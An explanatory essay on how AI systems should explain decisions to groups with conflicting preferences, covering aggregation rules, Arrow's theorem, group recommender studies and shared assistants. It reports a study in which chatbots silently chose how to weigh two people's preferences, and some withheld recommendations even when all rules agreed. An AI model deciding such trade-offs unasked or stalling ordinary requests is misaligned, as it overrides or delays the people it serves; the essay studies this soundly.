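# Explaining AI decisions to a group whose members hold conflicting values

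## What changes when an explanation is given to a group

An explanation of an AI decision tells people why a system reached one outcome rather than another. Researchers in explainable AI have mostly had a single listener in mind, such as a doctor looking at a diagnosis or a shopper looking at a recommended book. But many decisions affect several people at once. A program that draws up a school timetable affects all the teachers, and one that proposes a film for a family affects both parents and children. When those people want different things, the explanation has to address their disagreement as well as the outcome, and those who lost out will read it alongside those who got their way.

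The familiar case is an explanation given to one person. A woman applies to a bank for a loan, the bank's software turns her down, and she asks why. She and the bank agree that the software is meant to identify people who will repay. A good answer gives the facts that counted against her, such as debts that are high for her income, and may add what she could change before applying again. She can dislike the answer or dispute its facts, but everything in it concerns her, and no other applicant needs to hear it. In the European Union, she also has some legal support. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) describes the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as introducing a right of explanation for automated decisions.

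Suppose the five members of a co-op ask an AI system to choose a use for their spare room. Each member privately rates four possible uses from 1 to 10. This is the shared-room example.

| | Workshop | Reading room | Prayer room | Playroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Member 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Member 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Member 4 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Member 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
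| Total | 30 | 27 | 19 | 26 |

The system adds up the ratings and picks the workshop. When member 1 asks why, it explains that three of the five members badly wanted a workshop and only one wanted a prayer room. This matches the ratings and satisfies member 1. But to member 4, who considers prayer a duty, the same explanation sounds like a head count that weighed worship against a hobby. Softening the explanation for member 4 by saying the prayer room came close would be false, because it came last, and saying that only one member wanted it would let the other four easily guess who.

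An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the members' separate ratings or rankings into one choice for the group. The most familiar rule, used here on the twenty ratings, adds up each use's ratings and picks the highest total. Another rule picks the use whose lowest rating is highest. On the same numbers, it would pick the reading room, which nobody rated below 4. So when member 4 asks "why the workshop?", part of the answer is that the workshop had the highest total. The answer also has to explain why totals should settle the matter, which is harder.

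Most of the evidence on explaining AI decisions to groups comes from group recommender systems, which recommend one item, or one list of items, to several people who will use it together. MusicFX, an early example, chose gym music to suit whoever was exercising there, and PolyLens recommended films to small groups. Researchers have worked on these systems for more than twenty years, but according to *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025), an opinion article on why the field has lagged, nobody had put one into large-scale use. This is partly because researchers built most of them to answer a research question and never passed them on. The article adds that people already make joint decisions in messaging apps and have little reason to switch to a separate platform. The lack of large-scale use weakens the evidence, because data sets rarely record what real groups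 chose, and researchers have tested many of the newer systems, which learn from data how to combine preferences, mainly on synthetic groups.

### What the explanation is for

*Explanations for Groups* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) begins with the goals that earlier researchers had set for explanations to one user. Transparency means that the user can see why the system recommended an item, trust means that the user grows more confident in the system, and effectiveness means that the user makes better choices with its help. The goals also include efficiency (choosing faster), scrutability (being able to manage the profile the system keeps of the user) and persuasiveness (changing what the user chooses). Persuasiveness can conflict with the other goals, since a shop may want an explanation that sells the item while the customer wants one that helps them judge it accurately. Felfernig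 and colleagues report that earlier work already separated these two aims.

Researchers add three aims for explanations given to groups: fairness, consensus and optimality. An explanation serves fairness if it shows that the system took every member's preferences into account as far as it could. It serves consensus if it helps the members agree on the decision, and optimality if it helps them reach the best or nearly the best decision available. The first two aims don't apply to an individual loan applicant, because the bank had nobody else's preferences to reconcile with hers. Researchers have since added privacy, meaning that an explanation should not disclose what a member told the system in confidence. In practice, experimenters use questionnaires to measure perceived fairness and consensus, so an explanation can score well on fairness without making the decision any fairer.

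These goals conflict even in harmless cases. One sample explanation in Felfernig and colleagues recommends a 20-megapixel camera priced at 459 because Paul set a maximum price of 500 and Joe a minimum of 18 megapixels. Paul and Joe can see that the system respected their limits, but everyone can also see who has the tightest budget. In another sample, the only reason given is that groups that like one item also like the other. This reveals no individual's preferences, but Paul cannot tell from it whether the system considered his limit.

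Whether a system can explain a decision in terms of individual members or only the group depends partly on how it was built. Some systems predict a rating for each member and then combine the predictions. PolyLens worked this way and displayed each member's predicted rating beside the group's, which is about the simplest kind of group explanation. Other systems merge the members into a single group profile at the start, so their explanations can refer only to the group as a whole. This protects the members somewhat, but member 4 could learn from such a system only that the co-op as a whole likes workshops.

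A third sample explanation in the chapter is meant to be tactful. It acknowledges that the reader does not much like the item and adds that a close friend, Peter, thinks it is an excellent choice. This may well bring the group closer to agreement, but it also reveals Peter's opinion and uses the friendship to influence the reader. If the reader is a stubborn dissenter, it is hard to distinguish helping the group reach consensus from pressuring that person to give in.

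### A goal the listener cannot see

Kraus and colleagues give the clearest account of why explaining a decision to a group is a separate problem from explaining it to one person. They use "multi-agent environments" to mean settings where several people (or robots) with possibly conflicting preferences depend on one decision. Scheduling jobs on many factory machines does not qualify, because the machines have no preferences.

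They describe ordinary explainable AI as dealing with black boxes whose purpose everyone accepts. A neural network that classifies images should classify them accurately, and the user wants to know how it got its answer. When several people are involved, the listener may not even know what the system was trying to achieve, because that depends on other people's preferences, which the listener cannot see. People therefore need explanations even of simple algorithms. If a system just adds five numbers, Member 4 still cannot understand the choice of the workshop without knowing that the system adds, and something about the numbers it added.

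Kraus and colleagues illustrate the choices this creates with a shared taxi. An app proposes that Bob share a 30-minute ride with Alice for $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may annoy him. The app has several true things it could tell him:

- Alice's destination is on his route and adds only 5 minutes to his trip.
- Dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers.
- Alice is paying $30.
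- Alice teaches at 8 and would be late if he went first.
- Sharing saves him $10.

The saving appeals to Bob's own interest and mentions nobody else. The 5 and 15 minutes together appeal to fairness, since the order he dislikes adds less time to his trip than the other order would add to Alice's. Her fare addresses envy by showing him that the person who gets out first also pays more. Her class at 8 is perhaps the most persuasive item on the list, but mentioning it reveals part of her daily schedule to a stranger. Kraus and colleagues want the explanation to weigh fairness, envy and privacy together, and no single sentence in this example does well on all three.

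Their other example is harder. Alice and Bob must each teach for four hours in the same classroom, at different times. Bob prefers the hours from 10 to 3 and can manage anything between 9 and 4. Alice prefers 10 to 2, can start as early as 8, and cannot stay past 2. The algorithm gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4, so each works some hours they had hoped to avoid. If each teaches in one unbroken block, this is the only possible timetable, because if Bob went first he would finish at 1 at the earliest, and Alice could not fit in four hours before 2. This is a strong reason for the schedule, but Bob can check it only if he learns when Alice has to leave. Kraus and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the system should tell him, whether it matters if the two are friends or new colleagues who have never met, and whether a chart of everyone's hours would be enough instead.

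Kraus and colleagues want explanations to increase the user's satisfaction, and they propose that a system learn to predict which of several candidate explanations will please a given user most. They assume that every candidate is true, but a selection of true statements may still mislead. If the app tells Bob only about his $10, he may go home happy without learning that the system weighed his time against Alice's. Kraus and colleagues list the ethics of concealing information among the problems to solve. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment, so its value lies in its statement of the problem.

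### Tastes, interests and values

A rating does not show the reason behind it. Member 4 might have given the prayer room a 10 because they like quiet, carpeted rooms, because they need it and have nowhere else in the building to pray, or because they believe a religious duty should not have to compete with hobbies for points. Any given aggregation rule produces the same result in all three cases, but an explanation that is adequate in one case may fail badly in another.

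When members differ in taste, nobody thinks the others are mistaken. If a family cannot agree on a film, "most of you preferred this one" is normally reason enough. People who like the same thing can still have conflicting interests. Bob and Alice would both rather get out of the taxi first, and the decision benefits one of them and makes the other wait. A satisfactory reason here has to compare what each person stands to lose, in this case 5 minutes against 15.

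Members whose values conflict disagree about what should count, and therefore about what a fair decision is. Member 1 may think fairness means giving everyone's points equal weight. Member 5, whose highest rating for anything was a 6, may think the group's first priority should be to avoid leaving anyone miserable. Member 4 accepts that the option has the highest total but thinks the total is the wrong thing to judge by. The 2025 opinion article on group recommenders states that no single computable criterion of fairness exists. It adds that members will bring their own ideas of fairness to the discussion, some sincerely and some as a tactic, so the group also has to choose how it will make the decision.

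The boundaries between disagreements about taste, principle and procedure are not sharp. Choosing a restaurant becomes a matter of principle as well as taste if someone in the group is vegetarian for moral reasons. Someone who loses the vote on the film every week will eventually object to choosing by vote.

Most experiments on group explanations tested conflicts of taste. The systems chose music, films, television programmes and trips, so a member who didn't get their way risked a bad evening or, at worst, a bad holiday. The findings are reasonable evidence about similar choices and weaker evidence about taxis and timetables. They are suggestive at most about the shared room, because accepting a majority's choice of film doesn't show that a person would accept a majority's decision about prayer.

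### Assistants that already answer several people

If people make their joint decisions in messaging apps, the obvious step is to put the AI there, and the large AI companies have tried this since late 2025. OpenAI opened group chats in ChatGPT to which a user could add up to 20 people, for instance to coordinate a trip, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). OpenAI soon began to retire the feature. Since July 9, 2026, nobody can create or join a group chat, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, while members elsewhere can still write in them for now. Microsoft began withdrawing the similar Group Chat feature of its Copilot assistant, account by account, on August 18, 2026, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

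Shared assistants have moved to the workplace. Anthropic launched Claude Tag for Slack on June 23, 2026, and it was still in public beta in early December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel that works with everyone in it, so any member can see its work and take over where a colleague left off. On September 29, Holt (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that an administrator sets the assistant's instructions there and that everyone in a shared conversation sees its replies. If a team asks either assistant to pick a venue or a meeting time, any reason it gives reaches the members who got their preference and those who didn't in the same message.

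The underlying technology is still designed for one person. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built on large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots. They note that the standard conversation format for these models typically has a single "user" role for all human input, and that training commonly reduces people's feedback to one overall score. The risks they collect include assistants treating a bystander's words as the main user's and revealing one person's stored data to another.

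Some product rules affect what a group can learn about an AI's answers. In Claude Tag, one member of a channel can give a standing instruction that, according to Anthropic, then applies to everyone's threads there. A colleague who wonders why Claude keeps proposing the cheapest venue may be seeing the effect of someone else's instruction, and can find out by asking Claude what it remembers about the channel. Microsoft's Copilot for group chats in Teams, in public preview as of July 2026, draws on the files of whoever asks the question. If the answer rests on sources that some members cannot open, the asker previews it and approves or rejects sharing it. If the asker rejects it, the members are told only that Copilot could not share a response at this time.

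## Stating how members' preferences were combined

Nobody can honestly explain to member 4 why the spare room became a workshop without knowing the rule that combined twenty ratings into one choice. Most of the rules used in group recommenders come from social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. *Algorithms for Group Recommendation* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) lists thirteen such rules. Experiments on explanations have mostly used six of them, four of which can each be written as a one-line formula.

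### Four formulas, four winners

Let rᵢ(x) be the rating that member i gave option x, in a group of n members. Each rule gives every option a score, and the option with the highest score wins. The table shows the scores for the co-op's four uses, with an approval threshold of 5.

| Rule | Score of option x | Workshop | Reading room | Prayer room | Playroom | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
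| Additive | r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x) | 30 | 27 | 19 | 26 | Workshop |
| Least-misery | min{r₁(x), …, rₙ(x)} | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Reading room |
| Most-pleasure | max{r₁(x), …, rₙ(x)} | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 | Prayer room |
| Approval | number of members i with rᵢ(x) > 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Playroom |

The additive rule gives every member's points equal weight. Members 1, 2 and 3 gave the workshop a total of 26 points, which outweighed the 2s from members 4 and 5. Some systems use the average, which always ranks the options in the same order as the total. Felfernig and colleagues see averages as a problem in larger groups, where each person's opinion counts for less.

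The least-misery rule scores each option by its lowest rating. The reading room wins with a 4, although it is nobody's first choice. Felfernig and colleagues warn that this rule can select something nobody hates and nobody really likes, and that it can let a minority decide for a large group, since one very low rating is enough to rule out an option. Under the most-pleasure rule, one very high rating can be enough to select an option. The prayer room wins because member 4 rated it 10, though no one else rated it above 3.

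The approval rule treats a 6 and a 10 as equal. The playroom wins with three 6s and a 7, and member 4's rating of 1 counts no more against it than a 5 would. The result also depends on the threshold. If the system counted ratings above 3, all five members would approve of the reading room and it would win. With a threshold of 6, the workshop would win, and with a threshold of 9, the prayer room would. Anyone who had seen the ratings could therefore make any of these four rooms win by choosing the threshold.

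The phrase "above the threshold" can be ambiguous. Felfernig and colleagues use it to describe the approval rule, but their formula also counts ratings equal to the threshold. Under the formula, a threshold of 5 gives the reading room and the playroom four approvals each, so the co-op has a tie. In their experiment in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 3 on a five-point scale and counted only 4s and 5s. Telling the co-op that "most members approved of the playroom" would be true, but it would leave out the threshold on which the result depended.

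The other two common rules are easier to describe in words. The majority rule takes each option's most common rating and picks the option with the highest one. The most common rating is 6 for the playroom, 5 for the reading room and 3 for the prayer room. The workshop received two 9s and two 2s, so the system needs a way to break the tie. If it uses the 9, the workshop wins, and if it uses the 2, the playroom wins.

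The turn-taking rule builds a ranked list by having members take turns choosing their favourite from the remaining options. Over a year of restaurant dinners, everyone sometimes gets a restaurant they like. When the group is deciding how to use a single room, only the first turn counts. The co-op would get a workshop if member 1, 2 or 3 went first, a prayer room if member 4 did, and a playroom if member 5 did. A member who asked why the co-op got that room would need to know who went first and how the system chose that person.

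Similar rules can also lead to different choices. Felfernig and colleagues group the additive rule with one that multiplies the ratings, because both use every member's preferences. Multiplying gives the reading room 4,200 and the workshop 2,592, because the workshop's two ratings of 2 lower a product far more than a sum.

When someone tells member 4 that the workshop scored 30, member 4 can reply that the prayer room has the highest rating in the table. Member 5 can add that four of the five members rated the playroom in the upper half of the scale. All three statements are true, but the members disagree about which one should decide the matter. The ratings don't determine that, so an explanation has to defend the rule for combining them as well as the result.

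### When the choice of rule matters

How much depends on the rule varies with the way the members disagree. Barile and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Social Choice-Based Aggregation Strategies for Group Recommendation*, define four patterns of disagreement, which they call group configurations. They compare the members two at a time and give each pair a similarity:

similarity(i, j) = 1 − d(i, j) / D

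Here d(i, j) is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two members' rows of ratings: take the difference on each option, square it, add the squares and take the square root. D is the distance between two people with exactly opposite ratings, one of whom gives the lowest mark wherever the other gives the highest. Identical rows score 1 and opposite rows score 0. To decide what counts as similar, Barile and colleagues generated 1,000 random rows of ratings and compared every pair. They call a pair similar if it would fall in the top quarter of those comparisons (0.539 or more) and dissimilar if it would fall in the bottom quarter (0.408 or less). The four configurations are then:

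- **Uniform:** every pair of members is similar, so all the rows of the table look much alike.
- **Divergent:** every pair is dissimilar.
- **Minority:** all the members but one are similar to each other, and that one is dissimilar to all the rest.
- **Coalitional:** the members form two blocs of roughly equal size, similar within each bloc and dissimilar across the two.

Barile and colleagues tried and rejected correlation, a seemingly simpler method that measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. Suppose one person rates ten restaurants alternately 1 and 2, and another rates them alternately 4 and 5. Their ratings correlate perfectly, yet one dislikes every restaurant and the other likes them all. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) nevertheless mentions correlations as a possible way to classify larger groups, where the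 same problem would arise.

On this measure, the co-op comes close to a minority configuration. Members 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.92, and any two of members 1, 2, 3 and 5 score about 0.6 or higher. Member 4 scores between 0.30 and 0.39 with members 1, 2 and 3, but 0.51 with member 5. The 0.51 falls between the two thresholds, so the group strictly fits none of the four definitions. The thresholds come from a five-point scale and ten options, so they're only a rough guide here. The calculation also groups member 5 with the workshop's supporters because they agree about the other three uses, even though member 5 gave the workshop a 2. Telling the co-op that "one member's tastes differ from the rest" would describe the table fairly well but misdescribe the decision, which left two members with a use they had rated 2.

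Barile and colleagues show a sample group for each configuration, with the ranking that each of the six rules produces. In the uniform group, all six rules put the same restaurant first, so the choice of rule needs little justification. In the divergent group, four different restaurants come first across the six rankings. The least-misery rule ties all ten restaurants in that group, because each received a 1 from at least one member.

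That divergent group also shows how a stock phrase can mislead. Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues explained a least-misery choice by telling participants that no group member had a real problem with the restaurant. They used this sentence only with minority groups. In the divergent group, it would be false of every restaurant on the list. The rule guarantees only that no other option has a higher lowest rating, which is harder to say in a friendly way and may be little comfort to the person who gave the 1.

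### What Arrow proved

A designer might hope to avoid these arguments by finding a rule that nobody could reasonably object to. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits this hope. He considered procedures that take each member's ranking of the options, from best to worst, and return a ranking for the group. The conditions he placed on such a procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets them out, are:

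- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure can handle any coherent rankings the members might have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every member ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences the group's ranking must always follow.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

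An earlier version of the entry also lists the requirement that the result be an ordering and never a cycle. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more members.

Simple majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. Suppose three people rank three uses from best to worst. The first person's order is workshop, reading room, prayer room. The second's is reading room, prayer room, workshop, and the third's is prayer room, workshop, reading room. If they vote on two uses at a time, the workshop beats the reading room, the reading room beats the prayer room, and the prayer room beats the workshop, each by two votes to one. No use can be ranked first, because each loses to another.

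Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure can meet all the conditions for every possible set of rankings. This includes rules that nobody has invented yet and whatever a language model might do internally. People writing about group recommenders sometimes cite the theorem for a milder claim, that no rule works best in every situation. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how well rules perform, which experiments could support or refute and the theorem does not address. Nor does the theorem imply that every group will run into a paradox. In the co-op, the workshop beats each of the other three uses in a two-way vote, by 3 to 2 against the reading room and the prayer room and by 4 to 1 against the playroom.

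The additive, least-misery and most-pleasure rules may seem to escape the theorem, since they never produce a cycle and have no dictator. They do so by using more information than Arrow allowed. His procedures see only the order in which each member ranks the options, while these rules also use the size of the numbers and compare them between people. If member 4 had given the prayer room an 8 instead of a 10, every member's ranking would be the same, but the most-pleasure rule would pick the workshop. Member 5 gave no rating above 6. Had member 5 used the whole scale, with a 10 for the playroom and a 1 for the workshop, the additive rule would choose the playroom by 30 to 29, again with every ranking unchanged. (A member who understood this could exaggerate on purpose.)

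Adding ratings therefore requires assuming that a 6 from member 5 means the same as a 6 from member 1. This is a tolerable simplification for films, but it is much harder to accept for the shared room, where the total of 30 depends on it completely. An honest explanation of the workshop would state the assumption, because it is the step that member 4 has most reason to dispute.

Other rules openly violate one of Arrow's conditions. One rule on Felfernig and colleagues' list of thirteen adopts the ratings of the group's most respected member, which makes that member a dictator in Arrow's sense. It is the easiest of the thirteen to explain, but probably among the hardest to defend to anyone other than that member.

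### Who chooses the rule

Every rule for combining preferences is open to objection, so someone has to choose one. Felfernig, Atas and Stettinger (2018), in *Decision Tasks and Basic Algorithms*, call this choice a meta-decision, a decision about how to decide. Their example is a group that agrees to elect its next chairman by majority vote and then has to settle what kind of majority it needs and how many rounds to hold. In most group recommenders, the developers made the meta-decision before any group used the system, and the members may not know about it.

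Some newer systems choose the rule separately for each group. The system in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) first works out what each of the six common rules would recommend. A language model trained on earlier participants' questionnaire answers then predicts, five times for each rule, how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find the result. The system recommends the option from the rule with the best average prediction. For the sixteen groups in the study, it chose the additive rule six times, turn-taking four times, least misery and most pleasure twice each, and approval and majority once each. The four coalitional groups each got a different rule. In a further run of 40 groups, it used most pleasure only for uniform groups.

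Each of the six rules is still easy to state, but truthfully explaining why the system chose one of them is now more awkward. It chose the rule because a model predicted that people would like the result best, and most of those predictions are based on the judgments of outsiders about invented groups. In the co-op, a truthful explanation would have to tell member 4 that the system tried six ways of combining the ratings and kept the one whose answer it expected people to call fairest, most satisfying and easiest to agree on. The method is also slow, because it runs the language model 30 times per group, which can take up to several minutes depending on the hardware.

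In *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups*, Mokhtari and Smits (2026) choose the rule for combining preferences according to who is in the group. Their system learns what each user likes alone and in company, and classifies each user as adaptable or not. It draws up a shortlist by applying the least-misery rule to the unadaptable members' preferences, then ranks the shortlist by the adaptable members' average preferences. If everyone is adaptable, it uses only the average.

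Suppose such a system treated the co-op's ratings as the members' group preferences, classified only member 4 as unadaptable and drew up a shortlist of two. The shortlist would contain the prayer room and the reading room, and the other four members' preferences would then select the reading room. Mokhtari and Smits regard this layering as an advantage for explanation, since the group can be told that the system put the unadaptable members first and then tried to satisfy the rest. But members 1, 2 and 3, who wanted the workshop, would learn that they lost it because they are easier to please. The tests used synthetic data, so no real group has yet had to accept that explanation.

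General-purpose chatbots also make the meta-decision, usually without mentioning it. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated*, Du (2026) studied what happens when users say who should make it. Each task gave a model two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint choice. Du generated 1,000 of these rating tables at random, on a 0–10 scale, and took another 1,000 from pairs of users who had rated the same five films on MovieLens, a film-rating site. In 600 of each thousand, the additive and least-misery rules picked different options. Another 200 were easy cases, in which both people had the same favourite. In the last 200, their favourites differed but both rules picked the same option.

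Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, responded to every table under three sets of instructions, producing 18,000 responses. The first only asked for a recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user authorised the model to choose a reasonable method, make a recommendation and briefly explain the approach. An automated judge classified the responses with the models' names hidden. On a sample of 270, human coders agreed with its classifications at least 98.5% of the time on the main points.

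When the two rules disagreed and nobody had said who should choose, the models nearly always made the choice themselves and rarely raised the question of who should. GPT-5.6 Sol committed to one option in 93.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.9% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 96.1%. One sentence from the user was enough to change who chose. When the user kept the choice, GPT-5.6 Sol committed in one of 1,200 responses and the other two never did. When the user delegated the choice, all three committed every time.

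The options they chose when left to themselves varied widely. The table gives the share of committed answers that matched the additive rule's winner. Nearly all the other committed answers matched the least-misery winner.

| Model | Random ratings, nobody named to choose | Random ratings, choice delegated | Film ratings, nobody named to choose | Film ratings, choice delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
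| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In one of Du's cases, the person asking rated option C 1 and option D 4, while the other person rated C 9 and D 4. C has the highest total, 10 against 8 for D, while D has the highest minimum. When the choice was left to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. The person asking would therefore get an option they had rated 1 or one they had rated 4, depending on which company's assistant they used.

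The models could apply the rules. Du told each of them to use the additive rule, and separately the least-misery rule, on 250 of the conflicting tables, and all 1,500 answers were correct. The conditions were easy, with two people and five options. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile had found in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* that models' accuracy at applying a named rule depends on how complex the group is and how the prompt presents the preferences, so a co-op with five members would be wise to check the model's calculations.

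The models also did not always reach the same result twice. Du ran the same open request twice on 250 conflicting tables, and the chosen option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. When Du presented the same numbers as a choice of restaurant, the option changed in 15.2%, 20.0% and 17.6% of cases respectively. Du therefore does not attribute a stable rule to any of the models, and warns that an answer matching the additive winner doesn't show that the model added anything up. An organisation that tells its staff "the assistant picks a reasonable method" hasn't told them how their preferences were combined.

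Du's experiment was limited to single-message exchanges with the preferences already in numbers, and the MovieLens users had rated their films separately, with no joint decision in mind. The delegating instruction also asked for a brief explanation, which may partly account for the differences between it and the open request.

### Asking the group before deciding

When the user kept the choice and the rules disagreed, the models almost always did more than decline to answer. In 99.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses and all of the other two models' responses, they showed which way of combining the preferences led to which option and asked the user which way to use. Du calls this structured deferral. As a procedure, it has four steps:

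1. Apply several reasonable rules to the ratings.
2. If they all pick the same option, recommend it and say so.
3. If they differ, show which rule gives which option and ask which rule to use.
4. Apply the rule chosen, and name it along with the result.

For the co-op, step 3 would produce a short message: "The workshop has the highest total, the reading room avoids the lowest ratings, the prayer room has the strongest single supporter, and the playroom has the most members above 5. Which of these should count?" Nobody has lost at this point, and everyone can see that there is a choice to make. The later explanation is also easier to write, because the group chose the rule and that is the reason for using it.

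Holding back a recommendation delays the group, sometimes unnecessarily. Even when both people had the same favourite, Qwen 3.6 Plus held back a recommendation in about 17% of cases after the user had kept the choice, while GPT-5.6 Sol always gave one. When the favourites differed but both rules agreed on the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol committed to a recommendation only 1.0% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 20.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 65.3%. Some of that caution is defensible, since a third rule might have picked something else. But a team that wants a meeting time will soon tire of discussing the least misery rule, and a group of five has to wait for its slowest member to reply.

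With Du's models, the question also went only to the user who was typing, although the ratings belonged to two people. With options C and D, that user would have a strong reason to choose the least-misery rule, which spares them the option they had rated 1. Asking the whole group removes this advantage, but once members can see which use each rule leads to, they will in effect be voting on the uses. Members 1, 2 and 3 would choose adding, member 4 most pleasure and member 5 approval, so the workshop would win with three of the five votes. Nobody would choose least misery, because it leads to the reading room, which is no one's first choice.

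The co-op could avoid this by agreeing on the rule before anyone rates anything, as a country fixes its voting system before an election. Members would then have to think about what the rule should protect, since they couldn't yet check which rule favours them. Member 4 might still guess which one does, and may have reason to say then that some uses of the room should not be scored at all.

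## Choosing what the explanation says

Before anyone gives a rating, the co-op can agree to add the ratings up, but somebody still has to decide what to include in the message announcing the workshop. The message could state the rule, report how each member fares, or try to soften the news for those who lost. It could also appeal to friendships, set out reasons for and against, or describe what would have changed the result. These kinds of content need different information, and some work badly when members disagree about more than taste.

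### Stating the rule in a sentence

The simplest explanation is one sentence saying why the rule picked the option. *Social Choice-based Explanations* (Tran, Atas and colleagues, 2020) gives one for each of five common rules. The table applies them to the co-op, with an approval threshold of 5.

| Rule | Reason given | Choice for the co-op |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | "it achieves the highest total rating" | Workshop, with 30 points |
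| Approval | It has the most ratings above the threshold | Playroom, with four ratings above 5 |
| Least-misery | "no group member has a real problem with it" | Reading room, with no rating below 4 |
| Majority | "most group members like it" | Workshop or playroom, depending on the tie-break |
| Most-pleasure | It has the highest rating from any one member | Prayer room, with one 10 |

The reasons given for the additive, approval and most-pleasure rules describe what the system calculated, while those for the least-misery and majority rules describe a pleasant consequence that may not have happened. The least-misery sentence can be false, as the divergent group's restaurants showed. The majority sentence can also be false, because an option's most common rating may come from a minority. If five people rate a restaurant 9, 9, 3, 2 and 1, the most common rating is 9, and the restaurant may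 well win although three of the five dislike it.

Barile and colleagues also tested a more detailed version of these sentences and found no benefit from either version. For the co-op, a detailed version might read: "The workshop received 9, 9, 8, 2 and 2, a total of 30. The reading room came second with 27." Members can check the addition, but in a group of five they could guess who gave the 2s.

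Tran and colleagues wrote two longer versions for groups that regularly decide together. One adds that the choice favours members who did badly in earlier decisions. The other says that a certain member's preference seems not to have been considered this time and that everyone has agreed to give that member priority next time.

The forward-looking version would contain two false statements if sent to the co-op. The system did consider member 4's ratings, which cut the workshop's lead over the reading room from 8 points to 3. No one has agreed to give member 4 priority, so the system would be making a promise on the other members' behalf. The promise would also be weak, because a co-op with one spare room may not face a similar decision for years.

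### Reporting how each member fares

A system can also report what the decision means for each person. In one example from Felfernig and colleagues, three people are choosing a camera. The text says that the camera's resolution satisfies two of them, while the third will have to accept minor drawbacks. It also says that the camera is much heavier than two of them wanted. A grid shows the same information, with a tick or a cross for each person and requirement. One person's row has one tick and three crosses, which a group score would not show.

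The report for the co-op could read, "Members 1, 2 and 3 get their first choice, member 4 gets their third choice and member 5 gets their last." This makes member 5 look worst off. A report in points would make member 4 look worst off, because member 4 gets a use rated 8 points below their favourite, while member 5's is only 4 points below. Both reports are accurate, and whoever designs the explanation has to choose between them. The choice affects which member the others feel they owe something to.

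If the same group makes many decisions, the report can cover all of them. Felfernig and colleagues measure how a member has fared by the share of past decisions that supported their preferences. The system then multiplies the weight of that member's preferences by

1 + (group's average share − member's share)

Suppose three people got their way in 4, 6 and 8 of the last 8 decisions, so their shares are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the average is 0.75. The system gives the first person's preferences 25% more weight, leaves the second's unchanged and gives the third's 25% less. It can truthfully tell the group that it gave the first person's preferences more weight because earlier decisions had gone against that person. This explanation works well for a weekly film night, but the co-op has no earlier decisions to draw on.

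### Repairing and reassuring

If an AI chooses a workshop that three members want and two do not, the same explanation may not suit everyone. Najafian and Tintarev (2018), in *Generating Consensus Explanations for Group Recommendations*, distinguish repairing explanations, for groups that disagree, from reassuring ones, for groups that agree. A repairing explanation typically acknowledges that the reader may not like the choice and gives a reason to accept it, such as that it is another member's turn to choose. A reassuring explanation tells members that they will all enjoy the choice.

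A repairing text for member 5 could read: "You rated the workshop 2, but it is the first choice of three other members." The system cannot honestly give this group a reassuring text, because every use of the room received at least one rating of 4 or lower.

Najafian and Tintarev interviewed 16 staff and students at Delft University of Technology. Each imagined a car trip with two friends where a system chose the songs. The five scenarios included hearing a song they hated, missing a song they loved and hearing one that everybody liked. In each scenario, they scored four explanations out of 5 each. There was a repairing and a reassuring explanation, each in a short version and a full version that listed everyone's ratings.

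The short reassuring text had the highest average in every scenario, from 3.4 for the hated song to 4.6 for the song everybody liked. The full version of the repairing text did better than the short one only when a loved song was missing (2.81 against 2.75). The study had 16 participants and no statistical tests, so such small differences mean little.

People preferred the reassuring text even when they hated the song. One participant noticed that this text didn't acknowledge their dislike, but was pleased that their friends would enjoy the song. Another liked the repairing text because it admitted the dislike. People may therefore prefer reassurance partly because they don't want to hear bad news. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings alone would be tempted to leave the bad news out, and member 4 would surely notice the omission.

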